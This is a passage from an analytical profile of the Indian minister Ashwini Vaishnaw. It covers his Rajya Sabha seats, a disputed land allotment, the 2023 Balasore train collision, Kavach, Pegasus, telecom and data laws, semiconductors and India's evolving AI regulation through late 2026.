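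The nomination puzzled politicians in both the BJP and the BJD. A BJP leader in Odisha told ThePrint that it had "flummoxed" the state unit and rejected the idea that it was a reward for loyalty to Vajpayee. Patnaik had promised Rajya Sabha seats to two BJD politicians, Prasanna Patsani and R.C. Chyaupatnaik, but neither received one. Both publicly welcomed the decision, though party discipline left them little choice. Damodar Rout, a BJP politician, complained more bluntly that in Odisha and Delhi "officers are ruling" while elected representatives obeyed them.

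Congress spoke of an "unholy nexus". Its leader in the assembly, Narasingha Mishra, said that no ruling party in India had ever gifted a seat to the opposition, and that "something is behind the screen", as The Weekend Leader's *RS by-poll* (2019) reported. On 26 June the protests forced the Speaker to adjourn the assembly at least five times, according to OrissaPOST's *Congress seeks Naveen’s clarification on BJD support to Vaishnaw* (2019).

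Mishra objected to Vaishnaw's links with mining businesses, his purchase of public land and his not being an Odia, a native of the state. He admitted that he had no legal grounds to oppose the candidacy and called it a question of morality. In 2003, Parliament had dropped the requirement that Rajya Sabha members live in the state they represent.

Patnaik announced the request publicly, but neither side has said what the BJD received in return, which may have been nothing specific. The BJD was not in Modi's coalition but often voted with it. The Week's *Vice-presidential election BJD keeps cards close to chest* (2025) lists the party's support for the withdrawal of high-value banknotes in 2016, the end of Jammu and Kashmir's special status in 2019, and the BJP's candidates for president and vice-president in 2022. A state government needs money and approvals from Delhi, and giving up a spare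 Rajya Sabha seat was a fairly easy way to stay on good terms. This seems the most likely explanation, though it is an inference from the BJD's behaviour.

### The plot of land in Bhubaneswar

Mishra's complaint was about the Bhubaneswar plot that Vaishnaw had bought for Rs 3.61 lakh in 2003 under the "discretionary quota". Open's *The Lie of the Land* reports that ministers used the quota between 2000 and 2010 to allot land to judges, senior officials and politicians at about a tenth of its market price. At that ratio, Vaishnaw's plot would have been worth about Rs 36 lakh.

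paranjoy.in gives its size as 2,400 square metres, which is probably a slip for square feet. Business Standard reported that another beneficiary, Pradhan's father, received a plot of 2,400 square feet. At that size Vaishnaw paid about Rs 150 per square foot, which is in line with the Rs 245 or less that Open gives for similar land in Cuttack. At 2,400 square metres he would have paid only Rs 14. The plot was therefore probably large enough for a house, but not the estate that the larger figure suggests.

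In 2014 a task force under a senior official, Taradatt, reviewed the allotments made since 1995, and the state cabinet decided to cancel them all, according to Odisha Channel. However, the housing minister, Pushpendra Singh Deo, said the government would look separately at allotments that ministers had made between February 1999 and May 2004, a period that includes Vaishnaw's purchase. Sambad English reported that every buyer would have to justify keeping the property, but that the state's anti-corruption police, the vigilance department, would investigate only those with more than one property.

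Mishra asked in 2019 whether the vigilance department had cleared Vaishnaw. A BJD leader replied only that there was no point in raising the matter after the nominations. Vaishnaw denied the allegations, saying, "I have nothing to hide." He told his accusers to investigate first and promised to speak after the election. As far as the published accounts show, he has not given a detailed explanation since.

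No finding against him has emerged, and ten years after the cancellation he still declared a plot bought from the authority in 2003. The most likely explanation is that the state never enforced the cancellation against him. He can still be criticised for accepting cheap public land, while a serving official, under a scheme that favoured insiders.

### Two years as a backbencher

In the Rajya Sabha, Vaishnaw sat on the committees for petitions, for subordinate legislation (rules that ministries make under acts of Parliament), and for science, technology, environment and forests.

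His best-known speeches were about the economy. India's growth had slowed sharply by November 2019, and the opposition blamed the government. Vaishnaw argued that the slowdown was cyclical rather than structural, so it would pass without basic changes to how the economy worked. He expected it to bottom out by March 2020 and wanted the government to encourage investment more than consumption. Deccan Herald later described this as a vociferous defence of the BJP. The pandemic reached India in force that March, so his forecast could not be fairly tested.

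On 5 December 2019, Vaishnaw spoke in support of a bill that cut the tax on company profits. He argued that lower rates would make Indian industry more competitive and help it build up capital, which fitted his emphasis on investment. He was still on the board of a pellet company, so he had a business interest in the subject as well as experience of it.

He also spoke on a ship recycling bill, and in April 2021 he joined the Press Council of India, which oversees standards in journalism. Even a respectable start like this would not normally lead to three ministries for a new member.

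### Appointment to the cabinet

On 7 July 2021 Modi reshuffled the cabinet and made Vaishnaw minister of railways, of communications, and of electronics and information technology. He took over the railways from Piyush Goyal and the other two ministries from Ravi Shankar Prasad, a BJP veteran whom Modi dropped. Indian ministers must belong to Parliament or enter it within six months, and Vaishnaw already held a seat from Odisha.

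Rediff's *From IAS officer to Modi minister* (2021) noted that he had overtaken veteran BJP leaders from Odisha. An opposition source told paranjoy.in that railway ministers had historically been "political heavyweights" with seats in the Lok Sabha, and called Vaishnaw a lightweight. This was accurate in electoral terms, since he had never stood in a popular election.

The most favourable explanation for his selection is his experience. Outlook magazine, in an article quoted by paranjoy.in, attributed it to a "rare combination" of work in the public and private sectors. Few members of Parliament had worked in district administration, at a port and for makers of railway equipment, and this background was directly relevant to the railways.

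Others emphasised his closeness to Modi. Deccan Herald wrote that he displayed his loyalty openly, and that his personal website opened with links to the BJP and to pages about Modi. It also reported that Modi and Shah first got to know him in 2012, when he started his car-parts businesses in Gujarat, where Modi was then chief minister. That is possible, but Gujarat officials could barely remember the businesses. It is at least as plausible that he met Modi and Shah through Vajpayee's circle.

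In 2019 Modi telephoned the leader of a rival party to get Vaishnaw into Parliament, which is better evidence of the prime minister's confidence in him. ThePrint reported the same month that people were already speculating about a ministry for him. Modi's confidence can therefore have had little to do with Vaishnaw's subsequent two years as a backbencher.

According to Rediff, Aparajita Sarangi, who had won Bhubaneswar for the BJP in 2019, was one of the front runners for a ministry. She belonged to the same IAS batch as Vaishnaw, so seniority in the civil service cannot explain why Modi chose him, and winning elections counted in her favour. Vaishnaw's advantages were his technical and business background and, it seems, Modi's trust. His background made him a credible choice for these ministries, but he probably would not have received three at once without that trust.

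### Re-election in February 2024

As Vaishnaw's term neared its end, the BJD again stood aside, nominating only two candidates for three seats on 13 February 2024. The BJP named Vaishnaw the next day, and within minutes Patnaik announced his support, "for the larger interest of the state's railways and telecom development", according to Scroll's *Odisha*. No BJD leader was present when Vaishnaw filed his nomination papers, according to Udayavani's *Railway Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw files nomination for Rajya Sabha polls from Odisha* (2024). On 20 February the returning officer declared all three candidates elected.

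ETV Bharat's *Vaishnaw, 2 BJD leaders elected to RS unopposed from Odisha* (2024) says the BJD had the numbers to win all three seats. This was a regular election, so the quota of 37 applied. OrissaPOST's *Notification issued for three Rajya Sabha seats in Odisha* (2024) gives the party strengths that month:

| Group | Legislators |
|---|---|
| BJD | 111 |
| Members expelled from the BJD | 3 |
| BJP | 22 |
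| Congress | 9 |
| Communist Party of India (Marxist) | 1 |
| Independent | 1 |
| Total | 147 |

(OrissaPOST does not make clear whether the 111 includes the expelled members, but the total comes to 147 only if it does not.)

The BJD could have won all three seats in 2024, and the third was reasonably safe. Each seat required 37 votes. The BJD had 111, exactly enough for three, and everyone else together had 36. A single defector could have cost it the third seat if all its opponents had united behind Vaishnaw, but Congress and the Communists were very unlikely to vote for a BJP minister, and the BJP by itself was 15 votes short. Defections do happen in Odisha. In March 2026 eight BJD and three Congress legislators helped elect an independent whom the BJP supported, according to The Wire, but the BJD was out of power by then.

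Patnaik's stated reason made more sense than it would have in 2019, because Vaishnaw now controlled railway spending. But Odisha would have had the same railway minister if the BJP had found him a seat in a state where it had a majority, so the BJD could at most hope for his goodwill. Ajoy Kumar, the head of Congress in Odisha, claimed without offering evidence that the agreement explained why central investigators had never raided Patnaik or his aide V.K. Pandian.

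Despite the partnership, the BJD lost the state election a few months later. The BJP won 78 seats to the BJD's 51, ending Patnaik's 24 years in power.

### Portfolios since 2021

Modi began his third term in June 2024 and moved Vaishnaw from communications to information and broadcasting, leaving his other two ministries unchanged. He still held all three in June 2026, according to Prokerala's *India proud of stable leadership under PM Modi in challenging times*. In August, Kerala Kaumudi's *Union Cabinet reshuffle* (2026) reported that the first reshuffle of the term was still to come. On 4 December 2026, Manorama News' *മോദി മന്ത്രിസഭയിൽ വൻ അഴിച്ചുപണി* (2026) reported that Modi was expected to reshuffle the cabinet before the 15th, so the table shows the position before any such reshuffle.

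| Portfolio | From | Until | Other holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | 7 July 2021 | Still in office | Piyush Goyal (before) |
| Electronics and information technology | 7 July 2021 | Still in office | Ravi Shankar Prasad (before) |
| Communications | 7 July 2021 | June 2024 | Jyotiraditya Scindia (after) |
| Information and broadcasting | 10 June 2024 | Still in office | Anurag Thakur (before) |

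## Work as minister of railways, communications and information technology

India's prime minister chooses the members of the central (Union) government and decides which ministries they hold. Each minister sets the ministry's priorities, approves rules made under existing laws and answers to Parliament for the ministry's work. Bills and large spending proposals go to the full cabinet or one of its committees, and a bill then needs a majority in Parliament. Permanent officials prepare and carry out most of this work.

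Vaishnaw has less direct control over the railways than his title suggests. The Railway Board, a body of senior officials, runs the trains, and a committee of the prime minister and the home minister approves the board's members. The money comes from the finance minister's budget. The Week's *India's railways boom* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the government announced four track projects costing more than Rs 9,450 crore, which the cabinet had approved. Vaishnaw can take credit for proposing such projects and for how fast his ministry builds them, but he shares the credit for funding them. He also has to answer for the system that failed to catch a wiring fault at a country station, though he did not cause the fault himself.

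### The collision of June 2023

The worst accident of his time in office happened in Balasore, the district where he had once been collector. *Recent Train Accidents* (Rajya Sabha, 2023) reports that the Coromandel Express from Shalimar to Chennai collided with another train at Bahanaga Bazar station at 18:56 on 2 June 2023. The express had run into a stationary goods train, and its coaches fell across the next track and hit the Bengaluru–Howrah express coming the other way (Onmanorama, 2023).

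Seven weeks later, Vaishnaw said in a written reply to the Rajya Sabha (2023) that 295 passengers had died, 176 had been seriously injured and 451 had suffered lesser injuries. Officials had still not identified 41 of the dead.

The Commissioner of Railway Safety, who reports to the civil aviation ministry and so is independent of the railways, investigated the cause. Stations use a system called interlocking, which should prevent a signal from showing green unless the track ahead is set for the same route. This system failed at Bahanaga Bazar. In another reply to the Rajya Sabha (2023), Vaishnaw explained that the signal showed green for a straight run along the main line, while the crossover ahead was set to the loop line, where the goods train stood. The driver therefore had no reason to slow down.

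The commissioner found that the fault arose because staff had altered the signalling circuits incorrectly in the past and made further mistakes while replacing the barrier at a nearby level crossing.

Vaishnaw went to the site and stayed until trains were running again, about two days after the collision. By then, according to *Odisha train accident* in the Bangladeshi newspaper The Business Standard, he had told the news agency ANI that he knew the cause, "a change in electronic interlocking", and who was responsible. He turned out to be right about the interlocking, but it was unwise for a minister to announce that he had identified the culprits before the commissioner's inquiry was over.

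On 4 June he said the Railway Board had recommended an inquiry by the Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI), the federal police agency. The CBI arrested three signalling employees in July and charged them in September with culpable homicide and destroying evidence. Mallikarjun Kharge, the Congress president, objected that the CBI investigates crimes and could not establish who was accountable for technical and political failures. His objection was reasonable, because criminal investigators look for individuals to prosecute, and the commissioner's findings also pointed to weak checks on signalling work.

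Opposition parties demanded that Vaishnaw resign, citing Lal Bahadur Shastri, who resigned as railway minister after a fatal accident in 1956. Vaishnaw replied that this was not the time for politics and that the priority was rescue and restoration. He kept his post.

Members of Parliament asked the ministry about a letter that had warned of defects in the interlocking system three months before the collision. According to Deccan Herald, Vaishnaw answered that a signal maintainer and an assistant had not followed the proper procedure on 8 February 2023, and that a train driver had noticed the problem in time. He treated this near miss as a mistake by two employees, but when staff can bypass a safeguard in one part of the network, the ministry has reason to check how they work everywhere else. It did so after the collision, and ordered staff to follow the protocol for alterations. The case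 that the ministry missed a warning is stronger than the case for blaming Vaishnaw personally, which is weak because some of the faulty work was old and he had been minister for less than two years.

### Kavach

Critics also asked why the line through Balasore did not have Kavach ("armour"), India's automatic train-protection system. Mamata Banerjee, the chief minister of West Bengal and a former railway minister, said an anti-collision device would have prevented the disaster. Kavach then covered about 1,465 km of route, roughly 2% of the network.

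Kavach brakes a train automatically if the driver exceeds the speed limit or fails to obey a signal. It requires equipment at every station, radio tags along the track, telecom towers and optical fibre, according to Prokerala's *Indian Railways recorded only 2 consequential train accidents so far in 2026-27* (2026). Each locomotive also needs its own unit.

Vaishnaw said the collision had nothing to do with Kavach, and he was probably right. Kavach is designed mainly for drivers who miss a red signal, and it takes its signal information from the interlocking, which was showing green. It can also detect another train on the same track, but the express was travelling at nearly 130 km an hour when it turned into the loop and had very little distance to stop.

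Still, the slow rollout is a fair criticism. By mid-2025 the older version of Kavach covered 1,548 km, according to The Week's *Advanced version of Kavach ready for commissioning* (2025), barely more than at the time of the collision. The ministry was by then waiting for an improved version, 4.0, and the first 324 km, between Mathura and Kota, was ready for commissioning that July. Progress has been much faster since. Vaishnaw told Parliament that version 4.0 covered 2,633 km on 31 July 2026 and that 6,290 locomotives had Kavach, according to the Indian news agency IANS (2026).

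India has about 69,000 km of railway route, so Kavach 4.0 covers nearly 4% of it, and the two versions together cover about 6%. Some of the new work will replace old equipment rather than extend coverage. In September 2026 the railways upgraded the first 108 km of the older system in southern India, according to Odisha Diary's *Indian Railways Commissions KAVACH 4.0 for the First Time* (2026).

Work on Kavach is under way on about another 21,794 km. Finishing it at the past year's pace would take about eight years. Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle, because Kavach's allocation for 2026–27, Rs 2,066 crore, is less than 1% of the railways' capital budget of Rs 2,93,030 crore.

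### Whether the railways have become safer

When asked about safety, Vaishnaw's ministry usually cites the number of "consequential" accidents, those that cause serious casualties, damage or disruption. IANS's *Rail accidents fall nearly 90 pc in a decade* (2026) gives the standard comparison, a fall of 88% from 135 in 2014–15 to 16 in 2025–26. Two more occurred between April and June 2026.

The fall is real, but much of it came before Vaishnaw took over in July 2021:

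| Year (April to March) | Consequential accidents |
|---|---|
| 2014–15 | 135 |
| 2018–19 | 59 |
| 2019–20 | 55 |
| 2020–21 (pandemic) | 22 |
| 2021–22 (pandemic; Vaishnaw takes office) | 35 |
| 2022–23 | 48 |
| 2023–24 | 40 |
| 2024–25 | 31 |
| 2025–26 | 16 |

(The figure for 2023–24 is the difference between two official totals.)

The best baseline for his record is 2019–20, the last year before the pandemic cut traffic. Accidents have since fallen by about 70%, mostly in the last two years. That is a good result, even if half the credit belongs to track renewal that his predecessors began.

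Deaths have fallen much less than accidents. According to a government release in Tripura Tribune's *60% Drop in Consequential Train Accidents* (2026), accidents fell from 1,711 to 678 between the decade ending March 2014 and the decade ending March 2024, but deaths fell only from 904 to 748. The Balasore collision, which killed 295 people, accounts for most of the difference. Without it, deaths would have halved. The number of accidents is therefore a poor measure of the risk of a rare catastrophe, which interlocking and Kavach are supposed to control.

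The category of "consequential accidents" also leaves out many deaths on railway property. In February 2025 a crush at New Delhi station killed 18 people, but it did not qualify because no train had crashed.

### The Pegasus statement

Vaishnaw had been a minister for eleven days when a group of news organisations, including The Wire in India, began publishing reports about Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments. Pegasus can read a phone's messages and switch on its microphone. The reports drew on a leaked list of about 50,000 phone numbers, which the journalists believed NSO's clients had selected as possible targets. The list included the numbers of Indian journalists, activists and opposition politicians.

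On 19 July 2021 he told the Lok Sabha that the story was sensational and that its appearance the day before Parliament met was no coincidence. He argued that a number's presence on the list did not show that anyone had spied on its owner, and that India's laws and institutions made illegal surveillance impossible. The Wire reported the same day that his own number was on the list, dating from before he became a minister.

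Vaishnaw was correct that a number's presence on the list did not prove the phone was infected. Somebody may select a number and never attack the phone, or attack it and fail, and only a forensic examination can find an infection. His own number was on the list, and nobody has shown that his phone was infected. The list did have some significance, though, because Amnesty International's laboratory examined 67 of the phones and found traces of Pegasus, from either infections or attempts, on 37.

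The statement was weak because he did not say whether the Indian government had bought or used Pegasus. His claim that *illegal* surveillance cannot happen does not rule out surveillance that the government considers legal. When he tried to repeat the statement in the Rajya Sabha three days later, an opposition member snatched his papers and tore them up. The Supreme Court appointed a technical committee, which reported in 2022 that it had found malware on five of 29 phones but could not establish that the malware was Pegasus. The committee also said that the government had not cooperated. As a new minister, Vaishnaw probably had little say over what the government would disclose about its intelligence agencies, but he chose to make the claim about illegal surveillance in his own name.

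### Telecoms and broadcasting

His first big measure as communications minister was to rescue India's telecom operators. They owed the government huge sums after losing a court case about how to calculate their licence fees, and Vodafone Idea, one of three large private operators, was close to collapse. In September 2021 the cabinet let operators postpone payments for four years and narrowed the definition of revenue used to calculate future fees. The government later converted some of Vodafone Idea's dues into shares and became its largest shareholder. This kept a third large private operator in the market, at considerable risk to taxpayers.

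The second was the Telecommunications Act of 2023, which replaced a telegraph law from 1885. It simplified licences and made it easier to lay cables and put up towers. It also kept the government's broad powers to intercept messages, suspend services and take over networks in an emergency. These powers received very little scrutiny because Parliament passed the Act that December within days of its introduction, while more than 140 opposition members were suspended.

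As minister of information and broadcasting, Vaishnaw inherited a draft bill to regulate broadcasters and streaming services. In 2024 the ministry showed selected companies a revised version that would also have covered many independent commentators on YouTube and social media. They objected strongly, and in August 2024 the ministry withdrew it and promised another draft. That November, Vaishnaw questioned whether online platforms should keep "safe harbour", the rule that protects them from liability for what their users post. He also administered the law containing that rule, as minister of electronics and information technology.

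### Data, chips and electronics

India had been trying to write a data protection law since 2017. A parliamentary committee proposed 81 amendments to the existing bill, and in August 2022 Vaishnaw withdrew it and started again with a much shorter one. Parliament passed the new bill a year later as the Digital Personal Data Protection Act. Companies generally need a person's consent to use personal data, and the penalty for failing to protect it can reach Rs 250 crore. Critics object that the government can exempt its own agencies. The ministry issued the detailed rules only in November 2025 and gave companies 18 months to comply with the main obligations.

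The semiconductor programme dates from December 2021, when the cabinet set aside Rs 76,000 crore to pay up to half the cost of chip plants. By August 2025 the government had approved ten projects with a planned investment of about Rs 1.6 lakh crore (Rs 1.6 trillion). Vaishnaw said in 2023 that the first Indian-made chip would arrive by December 2024, but it did not. In September 2025 he presented Modi with a processor from a state laboratory that had been making chips for decades before the programme began.

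Electronics manufacturing has been the clearest success. According to the ministry, production rose from Rs 1.9 lakh crore in 2014–15 to Rs 11.3 lakh crore in 2024–25. It roughly doubled under Vaishnaw, from about Rs 5.5 lakh crore in the year before he took over. A subsidy for phone makers, which began in 2020 under his predecessor and which he continued, drove much of the growth. Much of the work is still assembly of imported parts, and in 2025 the cabinet approved a further Rs 22,919 crore to encourage companies to make components in India.

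### Artificial intelligence

MeitY's powers over AI come from writing the rules for online platforms under the Information Technology Act, administering the data protection law and running the government's AI programme. It does not control copyright, which belongs to the commerce ministry, or the use of AI in banking and insurance, which have their own regulators. Vaishnaw can issue guidelines, amend rules and publish a consultation paper on his own authority, but a new AI law would need approval from the cabinet and Parliament.

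#### Guidelines first

In April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, he told Parliament that the government was not considering a law to regulate the growth of AI. That November, he met the large platforms after a faked video of a well-known actress spread online. He promised regulations on deepfakes within weeks, but they took more than two years.

In March 2024 the ministry told platforms to get government permission before releasing "under-tested" AI models, but it dropped the requirement within two weeks, after start-ups protested. The same month, the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, with Rs 10,372 crore (about $1.25 billion) over five years. The mission pays for computing power that researchers and start-ups can rent cheaply, for Indian models and data sets, and for training. Its "Safe & Trusted AI" programme includes projects on deepfake detection, bias and risk assessment.

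Vaishnaw announced an AI Safety Institute in January 2025. He designed it as a network of universities and research institutes, without a large central laboratory, and it has no power to block a model. It seems to have started slowly. *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which the ministry released on 5 November 2025, still listed the institute among the proposed new bodies, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026).

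The guidelines set out seven principles and recommended looking for gaps in existing laws. On 19 December 2025, the government told the Rajya Sabha that those laws and each industry's regulators were enough and it did not need a single AI law at that stage, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

There was a good argument for this position. Fraud and libel are illegal whether or not someone uses AI to commit them, and a law written in 2023 would have described models that were obsolete two years later. The argument is weaker for harms that no existing regulator is responsible for, such as a general-purpose model helping with cyberattacks.

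In February 2026, the government took its first binding measure of real consequence, amending the platform rules to require platforms to remove AI-generated content within three hours when a court or competent authority flags it. This leaves little time to check whether an order is justified, so platforms are likely to remove content before contesting the order. The same month, MeitY hosted the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the fourth in a series that began in Britain in 2023 as a meeting on AI safety. The Delhi summit gave more attention to development and wider access to AI.

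#### The turn towards a law

On 8 October 2026, at the launch of a World Bank report, Vaishnaw said the time had come for a regulatory framework for AI and promised a consultation paper within a month. Safety was "the most important point", according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). He called deepfakes a "nuisance which can cause huge problems in society", and said the consultation paper would also cover cybersecurity, psychological harm and skills.

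He kept some of his earlier views, repeating that AI "cannot be regulated by law alone" and needs a "techno-legal solution", one that combines law with technical tools. He said industry "has to take the primary responsibility". He also announced a tender for 5,000 specialised AI processors, half of the government's estimated demand, under a five-year supply agreement.

Two weeks later, on 23 October, he went further, saying that the risks of AI had crossed a threshold and that India should now have a law, Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026) reported. This reversed what the government had told Parliament ten months earlier. EconoTimes noted that he did not explain his change of mind or propose specific obligations. The consultation paper was now due in the "coming weeks".

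In the same speech he urged the countries with the world's leading AI industries to agree on common principles for evaluating AI. India would benefit from this more than most, because its companies and public services rely heavily on foreign models. On 6 November, as technology shares fell worldwide on fears of tighter regulation in the United States, he said India remained focused on becoming the "application capital" of the world for AI. He means using AI widely in fields such as farming, health care and education, according to Rediff's *Union Minister Vaishnaw* (2026). This is a sensible aim for a country whose whole AI mission costs far less than a leading laboratory spends in a year. But it makes regulation harder, because Indian law has much less power over the foreign company that trained a model than over the hospital or platform that uses it.

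The month he had allowed for the consultation paper ended on 8 November. On 6 December the paper had still not appeared, and MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). The newspaper connected this with worldwide concern about AI and encryption. The day before, Anthropic and OpenAI had announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. That is a good reason to rewrite a paper on AI safety, but it can hardly explain the whole delay, because the announcement came four weeks after the deadline. Until the ministry publishes the paper, it is impossible to tell whether Vaishnaw wants to regulate the most capable models themselves or mainly deepfakes and the platforms that carry them.
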